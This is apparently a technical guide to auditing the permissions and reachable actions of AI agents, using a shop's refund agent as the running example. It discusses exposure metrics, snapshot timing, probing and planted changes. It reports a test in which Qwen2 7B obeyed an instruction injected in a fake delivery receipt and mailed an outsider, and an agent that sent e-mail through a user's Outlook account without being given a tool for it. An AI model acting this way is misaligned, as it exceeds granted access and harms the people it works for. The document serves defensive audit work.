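Even a correct snapshot describes one moment, and an agent's access can change several times during a single task. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, propose a way to measure this. Just before each step, they count the permissions that the agent could use but does not need for that step, and then add up the counts:

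exposure = Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

Here Aₜ is the set of permissions the agent can reach just before step t, Pₜ is the set that step t requires, and the bars mean the number of permissions in Aₜ but not in Pₜ.

Their example has three steps. An agent reads an object, changes a configuration and sends a message, and each step needs a different permission. The exposure depends on when the agent gets each permission and when it loses it:

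| Rule for granting access | Unneeded at step 1 | Unneeded at step 2 | Unneeded at step 3 | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three permissions from the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Each permission when first needed, then kept | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Each permission for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the middle rule, a snapshot taken before the first step would list one permission, and one taken before the last step would list three. Both would be accurate. A shop that always ran its collector before the day's first ticket would get short lists, even if nobody meant to mislead the insurer.

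Yu and colleagues then replayed 12 simulated workflows in storage, communication and cloud operations, and added a rule that gives the agent every permission in its field. The table shows the average exposure by cause. The figures for permissions granted too early are the total minus the other two causes.

| Rule | Granted too early | Kept after last use | Never needed | Total exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
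| Every permission in the field | 13 | 13 | 91.33 | 117.33 |
| All of the task's permissions from the start | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Each permission when first needed, then kept | 0 | 13 | 0 | 13 |
| Each permission for its own step only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The breakdown by cause is more useful than the totals because each cause needs a different fix. Cutting unnecessary permissions reduces the total from 117.33 to 26, and granting the rest later reduces it to 13. The last 13 come from keeping permissions too long, and only expiry or withdrawal can remove them.

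The totals follow from how the workflows were built, so they are not evidence of how real agents behave. Each workflow has four to seven steps, and each step needs one new permission. Granting every permission at the start of a workflow with T steps gives an exposure of T(T − 1), which is 12, 20, 30 or 42 depending on the length. The average of these is 26, which matches the reported result. Granting permissions as needed halves the exposure. The figure of 117.33 depends on how many permissions the researchers included in each field. The replay is therefore a good check that their software follows the definitions, which is mostly how Yu and colleagues present it.

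In a separate test, a small language model, Qwen2 7B, chose its own actions in one simulated e-mail task. After the model had sent an approved message, it received a false delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another to an outsider. The model tried to do so in all 12 trials that included the receipt. The message went out in the nine trials where the model still had permission to send, and the system blocked it in the three where that permission had expired. The model then finished the original task. This shows that expiry can stop such an attack, but it is one case repeated with almost no variation, because all three runs under each rule followed the same sequence of actions.

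The simulator also leaves out the refund agent's main problem, which is the gap between what someone granted it and what it can reach. The simulator has no stray credentials or helpers, so the two are always the same. Yu and colleagues define them separately and note that an audit of a real system would have to test both. Their strictest rule also assumes that someone knows in advance exactly which permission each step will need, but nobody knows this for an agent that decides what to do as it reads a ticket.

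### Snapshots at fixed intervals

How often should the collector run? Suppose the shop takes a snapshot every hour, and the refund agent holds some extra privilege for six minutes at an unpredictable time. The chance that a snapshot catches it is:

p = time held ÷ time between snapshots = 6 ÷ 60 = 10%

The chance is 100% for privileges held at least as long as the interval. The table gives the results for the same six minutes at other intervals.

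| Time between snapshots | Snapshots per day | Chance of catching the privilege |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 1 | 0.4% |
| 1 hour | 24 | 10% |
| 15 minutes | 96 | 40% |
| 6 minutes | 240 | 100% |

Repeated events are easier to catch. If the agent gains the privilege once a day at random times, hourly snapshots have a 52% chance of catching it at least once in a week (1 − 0.9⁷). But many events in a computer system are not random. Snapshots taken on the hour will never catch a nightly job that widens the agent's access from 2:10 to 2:16. Someone who knows the snapshot schedule can also widen the access after one snapshot and restore it before the next, as the attacker can in Thomas and colleagues' game. Running the collector at random times, still about once an hour on average, reduces both problems.

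A snapshot can also miss a capability that existed during the inspection, because the collector's checks happen at different times. Suppose the code runner can connect to the order database but has no token. The collector looks for a token at 10:00 and finds none. At 10:01, someone adds the write token, the agent changes an order, and an administrator notices and blocks the connection. The collector tests the connection at 10:02 and finds it blocked. The snapshot will not list any way to change orders, although the agent had one at 10:01. RFC 9334 allows a separate timestamp for each claim. These timestamps belong on the cover sheet, where they would at least show that the two checks were two minutes apart.

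A signed snapshot becomes less reliable with age. If an agent's access changes at random, once every ten days on average, the chance that nothing has changed after t days is e^(−t/10). That is 90% after one day, 50% after a week and 5% after thirty days. An insurer who accepts monthly snapshots of this agent will usually be relying on an outdated one by the end of the month. The company running the agent can estimate the rate of change from past snapshots, but these will miss any change reversed before the next snapshot.

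There seems to be no good evidence yet about which interval works best. Alexander and colleagues knew of no study of complex attestations over long periods, and they listed the timing of repeated measurements as future work.

### Snapshots after a change

The collector can also run after any event that might change what the agent can do. For the refund agent, these events include a new or wider credential, a change to a server's tool list, a new sub-agent, and an edit to a policy or to the list of approvers. If the database reported every new token and the collector ran immediately, it would very probably catch a privilege that lasts six minutes. On a day with no such events, the collector might not need to run.

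The agent may also cause such events itself. Its job might involve opening an account, renting a server or starting another agent, and each of these can bring new access. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows why a record of the purchase is not enough. In its example, an agent is allowed to spend $20 on an isolated, read-only cloud computer. The payment is correct and the provider delivers on time, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential and can affect outside networks.

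The record of that purchase can be identical to the record of a harmless one. A program that checks only these records must treat both purchases alike, so it will either admit the dangerous computer or refuse the harmless one. The price doesn't show whether a purchase is harmless either, since an agent limited to one worker can sign up for four free ones under four names. A refund may also return the money without cancelling the credential that came with the purchase.

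Zhu and Wang's remedy is to withhold new resources from the agent until their capabilities are known. A broker, a program between the agent and outside providers, first stores the new credential where the agent can't use it. A second program queries the provider for the credential's permissions. The broker then checks those permissions, together with what the agent already has, against the limits for the whole task, and refuses the resource if information is missing. If the check succeeds, the agent receives a reference that works only through the broker, not the credential itself.

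In this sequence, a natural time to take a snapshot is after the broker has learned what the credential permits and before the agent can use it. With an ordinary trigger, the agent might act on a new privilege before the collector has finished. The broker can prevent this by holding the credential until the shop has a new snapshot.

In Zhu and Wang's tests, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a further test with Docker, which runs software in isolated containers, two harmless cases finished and none of 16 unsafe cases led to an unauthorised request to start a container. Zhu and Wang wrote the cases themselves, so the results show that the design works as specified, but not how it would handle new attacks. Their proofs assume that every new resource passes through the broker and that the provider's answers are authentic.

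Triggers miss changes that produce no event. If an employee pastes the write token into the code runner's settings by hand, the broker never handles it. If the database issued the token months ago for another purpose, the database has no new token to report. The vendor can also rewrite its refund server without telling anyone. The shop therefore needs to inspect at random times as well as after known events. The cover sheet should state what prompted each snapshot, so that an insurer can tell whether anyone was looking for changes that produced no event.

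## How an auditor tests the snapshot

A recent snapshot with a valid signature can still be wrong in two ways. It may leave out an effect that the agent can reach (an omission), as when the refund agent's snapshot doesn't list order changes. Or it may list an effect that the agent can't reach (an overstatement), as when it still lists refunds after the payment company has cancelled the shop's payment token.

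Leaving a capability out of the snapshot is usually more dangerous than listing one the agent doesn't have, because people can't guard against a capability they don't know about. But an overstatement may lead an insurer to charge for a risk that doesn't exist.

The auditor can express both errors as rates:

omission rate = reachable effects missing from the snapshot ÷ all reachable effects

overstatement rate = listed effects that the agent can't reach ÷ all listed effects

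The overstatement rate is fairly easy to measure because the auditor can try every effect the snapshot lists. Nobody has a list of all reachable effects, so the omission rate is much harder to estimate, and most of the work of an audit is looking for omissions.

A failed attempt doesn't always prove that the snapshot overstates what the helper can do. Suppose the snapshot lists e-mailing outsiders as a capability because only the helper's instructions forbid it. The entry is wrong if the mail server rejects a test message, but it is still correct if the helper's model declines to send one, because the model might send a different message.

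### Why the auditor writes the calls

An agent may decline to take a route that is still available to it. Suppose an auditor asks the refund agent to change the price on an order and the model declines. The auditor has learned how this model responds to this wording, but the write token is still in the code runner's environment.

To test the route without the model, the auditor writes the structured text that the model would have produced, in this case a run_code call containing a program that changes a test order. The auditor gives this text to the runtime, which applies its usual checks and adds its usual credentials, so only the choice of call is artificial.

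Calling a service from the auditor's own computer would skip those checks. In *My agents weren't allowed to use the tool I was testing*, Saxton (2026) describes planning a two-week trial of a new search tool on a home system with several agents. Every agent's file named the tool, and the service answered correctly when Saxton called it directly. But no allow list included it, and when Saxton ran a scheduled job in the normal way, the permission layer refused the call. The agents had instructions to fall back on the old search tool, so the trial would have compared the old tool with itself. A collector that relied on the agents' files would have overstated the agents' capabilities.

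Saxton adds that an interactive session, a sub-agent and a scheduled job each have their own permissions, so a call that succeeds in one may fail in another. The auditor therefore has to repeat the probes for every way the shop starts the refund agent.

### Testing what the agent would do

Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) presents AgentTrust, open-source software that tests behaviour rather than routes. It reads an agent's declared skills and generates three kinds of test message. For a weather agent, these might be a request within its skills (the weather in Paris), one clearly outside them (scheduling a meeting) and one that only sounds related (how much snow Boston got last winter). According to Red Hat, agents overstep most often on the third kind.

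AgentTrust combines a language model's rating of each reply, from 0 to 1, with a log of the tools the agent used. If the agent used a declared tool on a request outside its skills, AgentTrust halves the rating. If the agent used an undeclared tool, its score for the whole test drops to zero, even if it replied with a polite refusal.

Suppose AgentTrust prompts the refund agent to change the delivery address on an order. If the agent declines and uses no tool, it gets a high rating, even though it could have made the change with the write token. If it makes the change, the log shows only a call to run_code. AgentTrust may classify run_code as fitting the agent's declared skills, and it would then only halve the rating, as it would for a harmless lookup.

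Red Hat acknowledges that the model rating the replies may share weaknesses with the agent, and that AgentTrust tests only single exchanges. Agents with dozens of tools are also hard to test, because ordinary requests may never use some of them. The article gives no error rates. Even so, an insurer might want such a test alongside an audit of the snapshot, as rough evidence of how likely a reachable effect is.

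### Before the first probe

Nobody appears to have published a trial of this whole procedure. The available evidence covers individual steps, and much of it comes from people who tested their own systems.

The auditor and the shop should first agree on what they are testing, because either side could later reinterpret a vague claim. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, calls a claim auditable if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding whether it holds. "The refund agent can't change orders" does not meet this standard.

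A better claim is that at 10:00 on 14 October, under version 3 of the collector's rules, the agent had no way to change an order in orders-db. The auditor could settle whether this is true using the database's permission records and their own log of probes, and a single changed test order would refute it.

The auditor can't run every test on a copy of the system, because the copy may lack a stray token that the live system holds. Probes should go through the live runtime but act on dummy targets, such as a test customer, a few test orders and a mailbox that the auditor controls. A payment company's test mode usually requires a different token, so a refund there would not test the real one. Instead, the shop can buy something from itself for a dollar, and the auditor can refund it with the real token.

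The incidents in 2026 in which AI companies' models broke into real organisations during tests are a reason to be careful. Leaving the model out removes much of that risk, because the auditor decides beforehand what every program will do. Each step also needs its own access and precautions:

| Step | Access the auditor needs | How to protect the live system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rebuild the record | Read access to the runtime, its environment and its list of administrators | Use read-only accounts and never copy the credentials themselves |
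| 2. Confirm listed effects | Permission to submit calls through the runtime | Use test orders and small amounts |
| 3. Try closed routes | The same, plus a dummy target behind each check | Make sure that a successful call would do no harm |
| 4. Try a fixed list of outcomes | The same, plus permission to run programs in the sandbox | Agree on the programs and hours, and have someone ready to cut the connection |
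| 5. Compare with providers' records | Exports from the database, the mail server and the payment company | Let each provider make its own export |
| 6. Plant changes | An administrator who makes the changes in secret | Keep each change narrow, make it expire and confirm its removal |
| 7. Resubmit an old snapshot | An earlier signed snapshot and a way to submit it | Warn the insurer, so that nobody bases a decision on it |

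### Rebuilding the record and confirming its entries

The auditor should start by running a second collector before reading the shop's snapshot, because someone who knows what the shop found will tend to find the same things. Ideally, different people wrote this collector, so that it isn't missing the same rules as the shop's. The auditor then compares its result with the snapshot.

If the hashes differ, the auditor compares the individual entries. If the auditor's snapshot has an extra entry for changing orders, someone may have added the token between the two inspections. Or the shop's collector may have had no access to the code runner's environment, or no rule for handling a token it found there. Running both collectors again at the same time would show whether timing was the cause.

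In their study of approval steps, Yao and colleagues had an AI coding agent read the source code of the 41 open-source clients. A coding agent from another company independently repeated the work for 20 of them and reached the same result every time. This agreement is encouraging, but both agents may have learned from much of the same public code and could therefore make the same mistakes.

Next, the auditor confirms the shop's entries with harmless calls. For the refund agent, these calls read a test order, refund the dollar purchase and have the helper send a message to the auditor's mailbox. The auditor tests a limit with one call on each side of it. A refund of $200 should go through without approval and one of $201 should not, so the shop needs test purchases of those sizes too.

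Some effects can't be tested harmlessly. To confirm that the agent could delete the order database, for example, the auditor should rely on the database's permission records rather than delete the database.

It is easy to neglect checking that permitted calls work. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) criticize studies for almost always omitting the false denial rate, the share of legitimate requests that a system refuses. By the usual measures, a system that refused everything would look perfectly secure. An auditor who tested only forbidden calls might likewise approve a snapshot that repeatedly overstates what the agent can do. If a permitted refund fails, the auditor should find the cause before changing the entry, because the refund server may only have been down temporarily.

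### Trying closed routes

The snapshot also lists routes that the collector found closed, such as an update through query_orders. The auditor tries each one on a dummy target and varies the attempt, for example by changing the capitalization of a tool's name or hiding an update inside a search request.

*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (2026), which describes a design for deciding which MCP servers an agent may connect to, reports that its software refused all 31 attempts to get around its list of permitted tools and all 12 invalid requests to connect a server. Testing had also exposed a weakness in how an earlier version tied an approval to a server's address, and the developers fixed it. They wrote the attacks themselves, so the lack of failures is weaker evidence than the discovery of the flaw.

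In those tests, each invalid request also failed at the check designed to catch it, which is a useful standard for any audit. If the refund server rejects a $450 test refund because the auditor mistyped the order number, the refusal is no evidence that the approval rule works.

*Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) examines whether MCP servers check a caller's rights on every call or only once, at startup. The researchers send calls to the server through a proxy and observe the outcome. An explicit authorisation error is evidence that the server checks each call. The shop's auditor could send one test refund with the agent's token and another without it. If both succeed, other callers may be able to use access that the server set up for the agent.

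Apparent successes also need proof. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) looks for MCP servers that return files they shouldn't. Its testers prepare files with known contents and, in most cases, check whether those contents appear in the server's response. Similarly, the auditor can put a long random phrase in a file that run_code shouldn't be able to read, then run a program that tries to read it. If the phrase comes back, run_code can read the file, because no error message or invented answer would contain the phrase.

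### Looking for routes that nobody listed

To find routes missing from the snapshot, the auditor takes a fixed list of outcomes, as AuthorityLens (Chen et al.) does, and tries to bring about each one by any route.

In *Your Agent Has a Side Door*, Greenberg retells a story from Michael Forrester of Accenture about an employee who wanted an agent to send an e-mail. The company had given the agent no e-mail tool, so the agent wrote a script and sent the message through the employee's own Outlook account. To find such routes, Greenberg recommends choosing an action and listing every way the agent could do it, including through tools, the shell, a browser in which the user is already signed in and any token in the agent's environment. The tester also notes whose identity each route presents to the receiving service, because that determines what the service will allow.

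Part of the test for the refund agent might look like this:

| Outcome | Routes the auditor tries | Routes that work | Identity the service sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change an order | query_orders; run_code with every token it can find | run_code | The account behind the write token |
| Read another customer's order | query_orders; run_code | Both | A different database account for each route |
| Send an e-mail outside the shop | ask_helper; a direct connection from run_code to the mail server | ask_helper | The helper |
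| Refund more than $200 without approval | One large refund; several small ones | Several small ones | The shop, through its payment token |

The auditor can stop after one success if the test is only meant to show whether an outcome is reachable, but has to try every route to help the shop prevent it.

The list should come from someone other than the shop, and nobody should shorten it once the audit begins, because outcomes missing from the list remain untested.

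### Asking the service providers

The order database, the mail server and the payment company each keep a record of who may do what. The auditor obtains these records and compares them with the snapshot. Every permission attached to a credential the agent can reach should appear in the snapshot, and every effect listed there should match a permission. The payment company should send its records directly to the auditor, because the shop could edit a copy. The shop runs the order database itself, so the auditor should watch someone export its records.

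An auditor can also use these records to find access that the shop's own documents don't mention. Obsidian Security's *Audit-Ready AI Agent Governance* (2026) describes an agent that helps new employees get started. Its documented permissions are to read employee records and write to one folder, but it uses its creator's administrator access, so it can read every personnel file, including pay. The example is only an illustration, and Obsidian sells software for finding such gaps, but the refund agent has much the same problem.

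Providers' records are also incomplete, because the database lists every active token but not where people have stored copies. If nobody can say who holds a token with write access, the auditor should treat it as possibly accessible to the agent and list it as unresolved.

### Planting changes and sending an old snapshot

To test the collector as well as the single snapshot, the auditor gives an administrator a list of changes to make and doesn't tell the people who run the collector. For the refund agent, the administrator might add a sixth tool for tracking parcels, give the account behind query_orders permission to update a test table, or shut down a sub-agent but leave its token active. The auditor then counts how many of these changes the next snapshot reports. A different hash isn't enough for a change to count, because the snapshot has to describe the new effect correctly.

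Surapani and colleagues suggest a good test for a credential left active. A user lets an agent query a database for an hour but withdraws permission after 45 minutes. The database should refuse a query at minute 50, even if the agent kept a copy of the credential. If the database accepts the query, a snapshot that lists the access as closed has omitted access the agent still has.

The planted changes should include some that are hard to detect. Surapani and colleagues use the term "runtime capability attestation" for tying an agent's credentials to its instructions, model, tool list and memory, so that a change to any of them cancels the credentials. A new token in the code runner's environment would change none of these, so it would test such a system well. An auditor who only added tools would overestimate how well the system detects changes.

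Workloft, a company that runs AI agents, built a daily scan for hostile or altered tool descriptions. *A daily scan for poisoned and rug-pulled MCP tools* (2026) reports that the scan caught all 20 planted descriptions and raised no false alarms on 42 real tools. Workloft acknowledges that the scan accepts each tool as it is at first approval, so it could treat a server that was hostile from the start as normal. An auditor can check for the same weakness by planting a few changes before the collector's first run.

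Afterwards, the administrator removes everything planted for the test. The auditor then tries each planted route again to confirm that it no longer works, because a forgotten test token would be as dangerous as the one the shop already has.

The last step tests the software that checks the snapshots. In reply to a new request, the shop submits its signed snapshot from March, which predates the write token. The software should reject it because it lacks the new request's nonce. For a harder test, the shop submits a fresh snapshot of a clean copy of the refund agent. The signature and nonce are valid, so the software must detect that the snapshot describes a different runtime. It must also accept a correct, current snapshot, since software that rejected everything would pass the first two tests.

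### What the counts can show

Suppose the snapshot lists 800 network addresses as closed to the code runner. The auditor tries 59 of them at random, and every connection fails. If 5% of the 800 were actually open, the chance of picking only closed ones would be:

0.95⁵⁹ = 4.8%

The auditor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the addresses are open, but almost 40 could still be open. Bringing the bound below 1% takes about 300 probes without a failure. If one of the 59 addresses turns out to be open, the bound rises to about 8%.

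The probes have to differ enough to count as separate tests. Fifty-nine attempts to read different orders through query_orders mostly test a single permission. The auditor probably doesn't need to sample the effects that the refund agent can reach, because they can try the few dozen entries one by one.

A sample from the snapshot provides no evidence about routes the snapshot omits. Planted changes are more useful for testing for omissions, but a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of the detection rate. If the collector reports 18 of 20 planted changes, its observed detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%, so it may miss almost a third of such changes. Detecting 90 of 100 would narrow the interval to about 82% to 95%.

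By the same method, Workloft's 20 out of 20 gives an interval from 83% to 100%, and its false-alarm rate could be as high as 8%. The agreement between the two coding agents in Yao's study could also be as low as 83%. These intervals assume that the tests are a random sample of real cases, but the planted changes are ones that a tester thought up.

The auditor can also estimate how many routes both sides missed, using a method with which ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose the operator of a larger agent lists 40 routes, the auditor independently finds 30, and 24 routes are on both lists. The auditor found 24 of the operator's 40 routes, or 60%. If the auditor also found 60% of all routes, the total is:

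40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50

Together, the two sides found 46 different routes (40 + 30 − 24), so about 4 remain that neither found. Chance alone could put the number anywhere from 0 to about 9.

This estimate is often too low, because the same routes tend to be easy or hard for everyone. Suppose there are really 60 routes. Both sides find all 20 easy ones. Of the 40 hard ones, the operator finds 20 and the auditor finds 10, with 5 in common. The lists again contain 40 and 30 routes, but now they share 25:

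40 × 30 ÷ 25 = 48

The two sides found 45 routes between them, so the estimate is that 3 are missing, but the true number is 15. If neither side had a login to the helper's runtime, routes that can't be found without one would not affect the estimate at all. The auditor should therefore report the figure as a probable minimum. Even that is justified only if the auditor worked without seeing the operator's list, since copying from it would increase the overlap and lower the estimate.

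These calculations don't cover deliberate concealment. A random sample is informative because errors don't depend on which entries the auditor picks or when. But a shop that wants to hide the write token can remove it before the audit and put it back afterwards, or give the auditor a clean copy of the runtime, and three hundred successful probes would not reveal either trick. Visiting unannounced, getting records directly from providers, and letting the auditor choose which running agent to inspect all make such tricks harder. Nobody can attach a confidence level to these precautions, though, without knowing how hard the shop is trying to deceive.

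### Eight questions for a reviewer

Surapani and colleagues also provide a checklist for use before an organisation deploys an agent. They want the organisation to answer each question with evidence, such as a log excerpt or a test result, and not with an assurance. These are the questions in shortened form, with answers for the refund agent:

| Question | Answer for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| 1. Does the system itself trace every consequential call to a named person? | No. For order changes, the database logs only the account behind the token |
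| 2. Can a reviewer read what a sub-agent may do, and is it less than its parent may do? | Its authority is readable, but the sub-agent for kettles keeps its access longer than its parent |
| 3. After the agent reads untrusted content, does a write, a payment or a message have to pass an extra check? | No. Every ticket is untrusted, and refunds up to $200 go through |
| 4. Does withdrawing a task stop calls that are already waiting or running? | Unknown until the auditor withdraws one during a test refund |
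| 5. Does permission for any operation depend on the model being truthful about its intent? | Yes. The helper can't check the reason that the agent gives for an e-mail |
| 6. Can a non-expert who approves an action understand what they are allowing? | No. The approver sees the amount but not the order |
| 7. Can a user contest an action afterwards, with a record of what led to it? | Not for changes through run_code, which bypass the runtime's log |
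| 8. Could two permitted tools together disclose more than the task requires, and does anything limit this? | Yes, query_orders and ask_helper could, and nothing limits it |

Surapani and colleagues write that questions 5 and 8 cannot currently be answered "affirmatively" for most deployments. For question 5, "yes" indicates a problem, so they presumably mean that most organisations can't show that their agents are free of it.

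This judgement comes from a literature review, not a survey of deployments. The reviewers' ratings support it better for question 8 than for question 5. None of the ten families of security mechanisms they rated scored above "partial" at limiting what an agent can learn by combining sources. Four scored "substantial" or "complete" at checking calls as they happen, which is the requirement behind question 5. Tools for checking calls therefore seem to exist, even if many organisations have not installed them.

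An auditor can use the snapshot to answer question 8 for the effects and rules it covers, because the reach calculation combines tools. The auditor can also check whether question 5 applies to a particular route. Questions 4, 6 and 7 need additional tests, such as asking support staff to explain what they have just approved.

### What the audit report should state

Zhao proposes three verdicts on a claim: "supported", "contradicted" and "undecidable". A claim is "supported" only if the records cover every relevant action and each action conforms to the policy. In an invented example, a firm claims that a person approves every e-mail its agent sends outside the firm, and its policy requires an approval from a separate authorisation server. The agent's log shows that a user confirmed one message in the chat window, but the server's complete log contains no approval for it, so the claim is "contradicted".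 For another message, the server's log for the relevant hour is lost and no surviving record shows an approval. The verdict for that message is "undecidable", and the auditor has to name the missing record.

Completeness is harder to check for an agent's reach than for its e-mails. If every outgoing message has to pass through one mail server, an auditor can compare the agent's log with the server's to see whether any messages are missing. No comparable record exists for the routes an agent could use, because an unused route leaves no trace. A single changed test order contradicts the shop's claim, but an auditor can call the claim "supported" only under the stated rules and for the routes and outcomes that the audit covered.

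Zhao leaves out sampling and the auditor's independence, and the shop's insurer needs to know about both. A report on the refund agent might therefore contain the following:

| What the report states | Example |
|---|---|
| The claim and what would refute it | At 10:00 on 14 October, the agent had no route to changing an order; one changed test order refutes this |
| What the auditor examined | The live agent as the shop starts it for customers' tickets, under version 3 of the rules and a list of outcomes dated 1 October |
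| What the auditor could not examine | The helper's runtime and the refund vendor's server |
| How the auditor knows | A probe for the order change, the database's records for its scope and the administrator's statement for the backup |
| Errors found | One omission (changing orders) and no overstatements |
| Closed routes | 59 of 800 tried at random, all closed; fewer than 5% are open, at 95% confidence |
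| Planted changes | 18 of 20 reported (interval 68% to 99%); both misses were tokens in the code runner's environment |
| Old snapshots | The checking software refused the March snapshot but accepted one from a clean copy of the agent |
| Verdict | Contradicted |
| Who paid | The shop |

The description of the two missed changes is more useful to the insurer than the 90% figure. Both times, the collector failed to find the kind of token that gives the refund agent access to every order. The shop should fix that part of the collector before it signs another snapshot.
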